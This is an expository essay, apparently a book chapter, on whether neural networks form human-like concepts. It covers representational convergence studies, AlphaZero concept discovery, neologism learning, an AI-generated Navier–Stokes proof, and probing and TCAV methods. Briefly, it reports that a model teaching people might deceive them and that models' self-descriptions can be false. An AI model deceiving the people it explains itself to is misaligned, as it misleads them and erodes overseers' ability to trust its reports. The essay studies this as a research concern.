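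They suggest three causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer ways of doing them all well, a larger model is more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favor simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Certain models that learn which observations tend to occur close together will then make the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

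$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. It depends only on the events, so a model trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't carry the same information. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their highest alignment score between language and image models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the shortfall is noise or a real difference.

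Some of the apparent convergence between models was due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models have wider layers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated models. Larger models also have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, there are more chances for a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, ran the same procedure, and counted only scores above the level this produced. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match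 in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree closely even on which items are nearest neighbors. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so an item's ten nearest neighbors could be quite unlike it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between an image model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more pictures to choose from, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

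When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable. So the models share broad categories but arrange the members differently. Short captions don't fully explain the difference, because longer ones stopped improving the match after 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models that do better on reasoning tests no longer match image models more closely.

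Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbors, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the same pair can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute the falling overlap at least partly to the larger collection, where an item's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, making the test finer. The contrast with pairs of the same kind remains, because those pairs faced the same finer test and held up far better.

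Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. They show that correcting the best score over many layers can produce such a drop. When they compared fixed layers, the correction did not reverse the trend, so whether overall distances converge remains open.

Another proposal is that models converge on the relations among items but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests this with the shortest network of links that connects all the items, which is meant to capture their overall arrangement. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by image and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the test adds little to what neighbor overlap already shows.

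None of this compares models with people, and two networks could match each other perfectly while both differ from any human. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that matching structure doesn't settle what the structure represents, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to look at what representations do in a task. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may also converge because researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning.

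### Comparing models with human judgments

Psychologists often use the odd-one-out task to compare models with people. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers looked at photographs of three objects and chose the one least like the others. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. People may pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

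In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million such choices by people about 1,854 objects with those of an image classifier called VGG-16. They used the network's numbers to calculate the odd one out in 20 million trios. They then used a statistical method to find the smallest set of properties that would predict the choices, which was 68 for people and 70 for the network.

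The similarities that people and the network found between objects correlated at 0.55, a moderate match. People relied mostly on what things are, such as food or animals, while the network relied more on how things look, such as round or green, or on mixtures of the two. The network's closest counterpart to "animal" gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons, so in those cases the categories behind their choices don't play the same role.

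VGG-16 dates from 2014, and a network trained on captioned pictures showed a weaker bias toward appearance. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, ran the same task on language models, including some that also process images. They collected 4.7 million choices from the models and extracted 66 properties that people could interpret and that corresponded to activity in several brain regions. According to Xinhua (2025), models that handle images as well as text matched human choices more consistently. Du and colleagues call the models' representations and those of humans fundamentally similar but not identical.

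People's ability to interpret the properties is weaker evidence of human concepts than it sounds. Mahner and colleagues examined VGG-16's properties with standard methods, including altering the color or shape of objects in the pictures, and these properties also looked sensible. They found the cages only when they compared the network's "animal" property directly with the human one.

Models trained only on text seem to do worse on what people learn through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compares models with people on about 4,442 word meanings. A 2023 preprint of this work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reports strong matches for aspects such as emotion but weaker ones for the senses and movement. A text model could therefore match people more closely on "unfair"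 than on "slippery". GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its training on images.

### Compression and typical examples

Human categories also have an internal structure. People agree quite well, for example, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share this structure, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They took the numbers that more than 40 models use to represent each word and had a program group words with similar numbers.

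The groups matched the human categories moderately well, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size mattered little, since BERT-large, a small and old model, scored 0.60. But the models captured typicality poorly. For most, the correlation between human typicality ratings and a word's position in the model was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues then compared how efficiently people and models divide up the items. Their score resembles the information bottleneck described earlier:

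$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

The first term measures how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, learning the group cuts the possibilities from eight to four, which is one bit of information. D measures each group's spread, the average squared distance of its items from its center, and β sets how much that spread counts toward the total. The models' groups had lower, and therefore better, totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency to keep their concepts flexible.

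The comparison is biased toward the models, though. The distances in D come from the models' own representations, and the grouping program is designed to make them small. People did not form their categories to do this, so human categories were almost certain to score worse. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference because it uses people's actual ratings. This weak match may not hold for the strongest current models, whose internal numbers outside researchers cannot access.

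### Mistakes and patterns that people can't see

A model's mistakes can show whether it relates categories to one another as people do. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's confusions with a human taxonomy. Suppose a classifier is evenly split between "oak" and "maple". Its uncertainty disappears one level up the taxonomy, because both are trees. If it is evenly split between "oak" and "shark", moving up one level doesn't remove the uncertainty. The two outputs are equally uncertain, but only the first follows the human grouping. The method depends on the human taxonomy, so a mismatch may also reveal a fault in the taxonomy.

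*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives evidence that the concepts trained models form can differ from human ones. The researchers added the nearly invisible noise described earlier to ordinary photographs so that a trained network put each one in a different, randomly chosen class, such as "cat" for a dog. They then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network correctly classified 63% of unaltered photographs from ten classes, where guessing would give 10%.

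The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because, although they correlate with the correct label, a tiny change to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. The experiment shows that networks can use non-robust features, but not that they use only those. Networks trained to withstand tiny changes rely on them less.

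In a 2020 article on adversarial examples, Buckner asks whether the predictive features that networks detect belong to the things pictured or are artefacts of how networks process the pictures. Lens flare, for instance, is an artefact of the camera and not part of the landscape. An artefact can still be predictive, since a streak of flare can reliably show where the sun was. A feature that belongs to the things pictured may be worth studying, but a scientist has to know how an artefact arises before trusting it, because it may vanish with a different camera or network.

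Differences in perception persist in much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A person who has a concept can usually still apply it when a picture changes slightly, so this inconsistency suggests that the models' categories still have different boundaries from human ones. The collection started from questions that some model had got wrong, so the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

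### Why the findings are compatible

Most of the evidence for convergence concerns broad categories, while much of the evidence for divergence concerns differences within them. A language model can separate birds from furniture without ranking robins above penguins as more typical birds. An image model and a language model can both group cars together but differ in which two cars they represent as most alike.

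For a lender, the finer differences matter most. SmartCredit and a loan officer might agree about nearly everyone with no debts and nearly everyone in bankruptcy. But the decision is difficult only for people near the cut-off, where the ranking of similar applicants determines who gets a loan. If Lucie's case was close, a high overall match would be weak evidence that SmartCredit and a loan officer would agree about her.

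Researchers also look in different places. The chess studies found human concepts most readable in the early or middle layers, while Mahner and colleagues used a layer near the output because it matched people best. So a single result can't describe a whole network, and there is no general rule about which layers are most like human thinking. Ilyas and colleagues studied inputs rather than layers, and showed which input patterns were enough to produce correct outputs. A network could respond to those patterns and still have a layer from which a probe can read "has whiskers".

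People also made most of the data, including the photographs and captions. Agreement between models, or between a model and people, may therefore reflect the same human choices rather than divisions that exist independently of people. AlphaZero is the best exception, but chess has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike creditworthiness.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason why very different minds might form the same concepts. According to the hypothesis, most details of a thing have no effect far away from it, and any capable learner will pick out the few that do. For example, the motion of each molecule in a room makes no difference to someone next door, but the temperature does. People and machines would then both have a concept of temperature because of how the world works, even if neither had learned it from the other.

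Wentworth and David Lorell turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about what they can observe. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, quantities they infer but don't observe. The theorem gives conditions under which one of Alice's variables must be a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could work out the value of hers.

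Suppose they both study loan defaults in the north and the south of a country, with many thousands of borrowers in each. Defaults in the two regions rise and fall together only because both depend on the national economy. Alice's variable is whether the country is in recession. The theorem needs two conditions:

- Redundancy: Alice can tell the value of her variable from either region's defaults alone.
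- Mediation: Bob's variables explain the whole connection between the regions, so that once he knows their values, the north's defaults tell him nothing more about the south's.

If both conditions hold, Bob's variables determine whether Alice's variable has the value "recession", even if he has never heard the word. This is because the two regions are independent once Bob's variables are fixed, but Alice's variable can still be read from either one. If Alice's variable could still vary, reading it from the north would give information about the south, which contradicts independence.

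A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice and Bob each have one for the same observations, each can be translated into the other. The result also survives small errors. If R is Alice's variable, M is Bob's, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two regions' defaults, then

$$H(R \mid M) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2)$$

The left side measures how uncertain R remains once M is known. The right side adds up how far the conditions fall short, so the translation is nearly exact when the conditions nearly hold.

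The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation when the agents predict different things, as a model of pictures and a model of captions do. It also doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple enough for anyone to find. It applies to agents with well-defined hidden variables, so a researcher would have to show that some set of numbers inside a trained network behaves like such a variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. A translation may still exist when the conditions fail, but researchers would have to find it by experiment.

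An individual's creditworthiness probably fails the redundancy condition. An assessor can't infer it from Lucie's income or her late card payments alone, and has to combine many facts that are each weak evidence. Two lenders could combine those facts into quite different variables and still predict defaults equally well. SmartCredit might therefore contain something an economist would recognize as a recession without containing anything a loan officer would recognize as creditworthiness.

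## Machine concepts without human names, and whether people can learn them

Some of SmartCredit's distinctions may match nothing a loan officer has thought of. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, represents this with two overlapping circles. H contains human concepts and knowledge, and M contains those of machines. King safety, which AlphaZero learned without human games, belongs in the overlap. M − H contains what only machines have. Kim and her colleagues argue in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) that researchers have mostly studied the overlap, although people could learn more from M − H.

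Their best-known candidate for M − H is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. But a single strong move is not much evidence of a concept, because AlphaGo might have found it by calculating further ahead than people can, without using any general idea. A general idea should also apply in other positions, and nobody has yet identified such an idea behind this move. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for ideas that recur in AlphaZero's chess.

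### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar ideas

AlphaZero picks a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The search yields a preferred line of play and several weaker lines. At every position along a line, each layer of the network holds a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that separates the preferred line (+) from a weaker one (−):

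$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Suppose a layer's three numbers are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the preferred line and (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) on the weaker one. The vector v = (1, 0, 0) separates them because its dot product is 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second. The method minimizes the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which favors vectors that use only a few of the layer's numbers. The inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The optimization problem is convex, so a program can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

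Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first filter, teachability, tested whether another model could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

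For the second filter, novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in the network's responses to AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in its responses to grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this filter is reasonable evidence that an idea is rare in human games, but weaker evidence that no player has ever had it, since players may know a plan and avoid it.

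### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles built on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

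| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses spread like these give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is less firm than the published figure suggests.

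In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. White could then give up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. Without the pawn's advance, White would be in a losing position. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

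The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One comment was that the positions were "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do".

The final puzzles were new to the players, so they can't simply have memorized moves. But they may have learned a general habit, such as looking for slow moves or worrying less about losing pieces, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players this strong already look for unobvious ideas. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't measure how much a general habit contributed. They describe no human control group that studied other puzzles for the same length of time, and no player studied one concept and was tested on another. The student network did have such comparisons, and training it on one concept also improved its play in random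 positions, so at least some of what it learned was general.

The study also tested only part of what having a concept involves. In Freiesleben's terms, the players showed some of a concept's functional role, since they found more of the moves it leads to. Nobody tested the abstractional role by mixing in positions where the concept doesn't apply and asking the players to identify them. Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and could only relate the concept to known ideas, such as gaining space on the board. The grandmasters probably learned something that carries over to new positions, much as Kuhn's physics students learned "force" from examples, but it is unknown whether this was the concept that AlphaZero's vector represents.

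### The case for new words

Chess players discuss games with words such as "fork" and "pin", but they have no such words for AlphaZero's ideas. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new label such as "sentiment-M" would remind people that the model's concept probably differs from the human one.

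A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" covers so much that it is rarely informative. Hewitt and colleagues think that a vocabulary for machine concepts should likewise give more detail than a record of a model's outputs and less than a list of its weights.

They answer four opposing views. The first is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since models have already gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poetry and code. They reply that people will never be able to follow how a model reacts to invisible noise in a picture, and that superhuman models will probably widen the gap. The second part of this reply assumes that superhuman ability comes from new concepts, but it could also come from faster calculation, which Schut and colleagues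 list as a separate source.

The second view is that existing words are enough, because a long description can convey any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true, but object that long descriptions are hard to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "courthouse" or "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words among people who discuss a model every day. But it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, since it shows that the existing vocabulary is clumsy rather than inadequate.

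The other two views hold that researchers need a complete map of a network's parts, or an exact account of its mechanism, rather than more abstractions. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone doesn't explain how the system works. They add that an "exact" account has no obvious stopping point, since it could go from layers to single units and eventually to the atoms in the chip. This argument is convincing against anyone who wants only a map. But a researcher who coins a word for something inside a network still has to check that the network uses what the word names, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

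### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed neologism learning. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one embedding for an invented word and trains only that embedding, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. The new word can therefore work only through distinctions the model could already make.

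In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To teach it a word for one-sentence answers, they added the request "Give me a ___ answer" to 700 questions, with the invented word in the blank. They paired these with sample answers about one sentence long and adjusted the word's embedding until the model responded in the same way. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the samples averaged 1.2. On new questions, the word closed 98% of that gap, so the answers averaged about two sentences.

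They did the same for six other kinds of answer, including flattering ones, wrong ones and refusals. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the samples. A word for long answers did worst, closing 36% of the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never seen a definition. A model's description of itself may be false, so they checked these descriptions with what they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the invented word in the request with its description and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Full descriptions, which a stronger model condensed from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed only 25%.

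Gemma's synonyms for its invented word for one-sentence answers included a strange one, "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the invented word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it leads the models to answer briefly but does not mean brevity to people.

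"Lack" may be less alien than that, since a person given such an odd request might also guess that the answer should leave things out. Both models also come from the same company, so the result doesn't show that models in general share the synonym. It does show why plug-in evaluation is an incomplete test of a description. The test measures whether the wording works on a model, which can happen without a person learning anything from it.

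The new words could also be combined. The researchers trained three at once, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. For comparison, they replaced the new words with five sample answers in the request. On the third concept alone, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the samples 28%. For all three together, a combined score was 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with the samples. But for short answers with many numbers, the samples did slightly better.

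Most of these concepts, such as brevity and flattery, came from people, so the experiments mainly show people teaching words to a machine. The third concept is closest to M − H because another model's probabilities define it, but nobody tested whether a person could learn it.

### Features that work like concepts

A word for a machine concept is useful only if the model has something stable for the word to name. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks often have only functional concept proxies, which are features that have the same effects as a concept in every task in some set, but not in some task outside it. A real concept can also become richer as whoever has it learns more, and Boge doubts that current networks have this flexibility.

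In one of Boge's examples, researchers trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum. The network had to compress its information about past positions into three numbers. One came to track the damping, which is how quickly the swing dies away, and another tracked the spring constant in the physicists' equation. The third hardly varied, because the prediction didn't require it. In another study, physicists trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. When they removed information about the particle's mass from the data, the network did no better than guessing in one version of the test. Both networks seemed to use quantities that physicists use, but Boge thinks it implausible that a network with no concept of particles colliding or decaying has the concept of mass.

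Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his trainer's unintended cues. Engineers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that are absent from other data. Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might succeed by using features that do hold in new data but for which no human has a concept. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without understanding them, and they couldn't get a description of those features from the network.

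AlphaZero's unfamiliar vectors are better evidence of this problem than the pendulum and the particle, which don't demonstrate it because researchers recognized the features in both cases. The researchers could recognize them only because they already knew what to look for, so the same methods would miss the features that worry Boge.

Boge would probably hesitate to call those vectors concepts. He rejects the idea that networks have alien concepts of the things in pictures, since changing a few pixels can completely change how they classify an image. He writes that we wouldn't credit a police officer with an alien concept for failing to recognize a fugitive who had put on a little make-up. AlphaZero's vectors are better candidates for concepts, because each covers many positions and another network could learn from them. But they might be proxies that work only in ordinary chess. The difference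 between a concept and a proxy hardly matters to a player who wants to win, but it would matter to a bank that planned to use one of SmartCredit's features for a new purpose, such as advising borrowers.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

AlphaZero could teach only by example, but language models can also answer questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models should teach people how the models work. A model would track what a person already understands and choose its next explanation or exercise accordingly. For example, a chess program that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow maneuvers, and set puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Kim and colleagues borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks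 just beyond what they can do alone.

They also propose a test of whether the teaching has worked. A rule assigns a value to each pair of input and output, such as whether the model would rate the output a good answer to the input. After the conversation, the person guesses the values for new cases, and the researchers compare these guesses with the model's own values. For example, if a model rates flowery answers highly, someone who has understood this should be able to predict which of two new answers it will rate higher. If the model's values aren't available, researchers can measure a later result, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

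The test suits unnamed concepts because it doesn't require anyone to define them. A loan officer who had learned one of SmartCredit's unnamed distinctions from sample files could take the test. But if the number behind that distinction usually rises with an applicant's age, she might pass by guessing from age alone. The test set would therefore need to include older applicants for whom the number is low.

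Kim and colleagues report no experiment and list several obstacles. Models often can't accurately explain their own behavior. Because the person's replies are part of the method, sessions differ and experiments are hard to repeat. A model might also deceive the person it is teaching. For safety-critical uses, they recommend methods that inspect the network directly.

### Mathematicians and a machine's proof

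Mathematicians recently had to learn from a machine on a much larger scale. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About ten thousand AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The agents proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to a singularity, where a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The proof came with code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

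Two weeks later, mathematicians had learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans." He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

The problem itself didn't make a proof impossible to explain. In August, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to help prove a related result about a simpler kind of fluid. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Buckmaster explained the proof's main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

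Two mathematicians at Fudan University soon began rewriting the proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the part that builds a swirling background flow, which keeps roughly the same form as it shrinks toward the singularity. Their version of this part runs to more than 175 pages, whereas OpenAI's whole manuscript has 166. They claim no original mathematics, but they add a simplified linear model of the flow near the axis, which helps readers see why the construction starts from its particular values.

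This part of the proof needed few new definitions. Lei and Ren describe the flow with established ideas such as stress, shear and pressure. One of the more specialized terms, the "admissible cone condition", refers to three inequalities relating the stress to the shear and the swirl. A specialist can learn it from its definition, like any other technical term. Seeing why each step was there was harder than learning the vocabulary. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh warned in 2022 that machines might change mathematical language so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could barely understand each other. Nothing in Lei and Ren's account suggests that this has happened here.

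Other mathematicians used the proof before anyone had fully understood it. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, took three properties of the flow from statements in OpenAI's manuscript without checking the construction. One was that, within a shrinking core, the flow is exactly symmetric around an axis. They then proved that similar flows stay smooth if the external force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. So people can learn what a machine's construction depends on while much of its reasoning is still unclear to them.

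It is also unclear which proof mathematicians are learning. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who learns the proof in the paper will understand an argument for the theorem, but not the one that Lean checked.

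## When a description in human terms is true of a network

Suppose an engineer tells Lucie that SmartCredit gave her a low score because she is overstretched. The engineer might mean only that anyone with access to the network can tell from the numbers inside it that Lucie is overstretched. She might also mean that the network uses those numbers to calculate scores. Or she might mean that being overstretched accounts for Lucie's score of 550, with little else contributing. Lucie will probably understand the third claim, which is the hardest to support.

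A concept can be readable in a network without being used. The small loan network described earlier could have a third neuron, C, that copies the applicant's income but has a weight of zero in the output. An engineer could then read income off C with perfect accuracy, but changing C would never change an estimate.

### Reading concepts off the numbers

The usual test of readability is a linear probe, the kind of weighted sum that found king safety in AlphaZero's layers. A more powerful probe, such as a second neural network, would find more concepts, but its successes would be weaker evidence of what the network itself calculates. If a layer preserves everything in Lucie's application, a powerful probe can work out anything that follows from the application, including things that SmartCredit never calculates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes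 a long debate about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers measured how easily a probe could memorize answers, and others reported its complexity alongside its accuracy, but they never agreed on a limit.

Been Kim and her colleagues developed a method that also tests whether the output responds to a concept. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe how it works. An engineer collects examples of a concept and examples of other things, runs both through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations in one layer. The vector c that points straight across the boundary, toward the concept's side, is the concept activation vector. The engineer then calculates a TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"):

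$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : \nabla f_k(x)\cdot c > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training examples in class k, such as people who defaulted. The gradient $\nabla f_k(x)$ lists how much the score for that class changes when each number in the layer rises slightly. The formula therefore gives the share of defaulters whose default score would rise if their activations moved a little toward the concept.

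In the small loan network, the output neuron adds A and subtracts half of B, so the gradient always points in the direction (1, −0.5). If the examples of overstretched applicants give c = (0.8, −0.6), its dot product with the gradient is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. This is positive for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 1. When more layers follow, the gradient can differ between applicants, so the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Researchers count a concept as relevant only if its score differs significantly from the scores of randomly chosen sets of examples.

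Kim and her colleagues tested the method on pictures with captions, such as a cab with the word "cab" printed below it. They trained some models to rely on the object and others to rely on the caption, then asked 50 people which was which. People who saw saliency maps chose correctly 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With TCAV scores, they were almost always right. This is good evidence that people understand concepts more easily than highlighted pixels. But the researchers already knew which two concepts mattered, unlike an engineer examining SmartCredit. The engineer's vector may also point partly toward youth if most of her overstretched examples are young.

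A high TCAV score also leaves open how much of the output other concepts explain. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this. It measures how accurate the model's predictions remain when they depend only on the listed concepts:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If the full model is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 80%, and guessing gives 50%, the completeness score is 30/40, or 0.75. In an extreme case, a model has ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 whenever an odd number of them are "yes". The ten inputs together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the missing one is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. So an engineer could list nine concepts that the model uses and still predict its output no better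 than by guessing. A high score shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict the answer, not that the network reaches its answer through them, because researchers calculate the best possible accuracy by training a separate, flexible program on the concept scores.

### Building a model around named concepts

An engineer can build a network that has to use human concepts, rather than search a finished network for them. A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. The first is trained on human labels to score an application on concepts that people have chosen, such as "overstretched" and "pays reliably". The second estimates the chance of default from these scores alone. A loan officer who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the estimate changes. Yeh and colleagues group such designs with other "self-interpretable" models, which can't explain an existing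 network such as SmartCredit.

In this design, every decision passes through numbers with human names, but the numbers can carry more information than the names suggest. Suppose the first stage gives overstretched employees a score of 0.90 and overstretched self-employed people a score of 0.92. Anyone who checks the scores against yes-or-no labels will find no errors. But a flexible second stage can penalize 0.92 much more heavily than 0.90, and then the decision depends on self-employment, which isn't on the list of concepts. Researchers call this leakage. Training both stages together encourages leakage whenever the named concepts omit something that helps predict default, because passing on the extra information reduces the error.

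Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this particular channel, but it also treats slightly and severely overstretched people alike. Even then, the first stage could wrongly mark some self-employed people as overstretched, and these mistakes would carry the same information. The engineer can also train the first stage on the human labels alone, so that it isn't trained to improve the second stage's estimates, though some information may still get through. As a simple check, the engineer can change 0.92 to 0.90 by hand. If the estimate changes a lot, "overstretched" is a misleading name for the number.

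### Looking for features without a list

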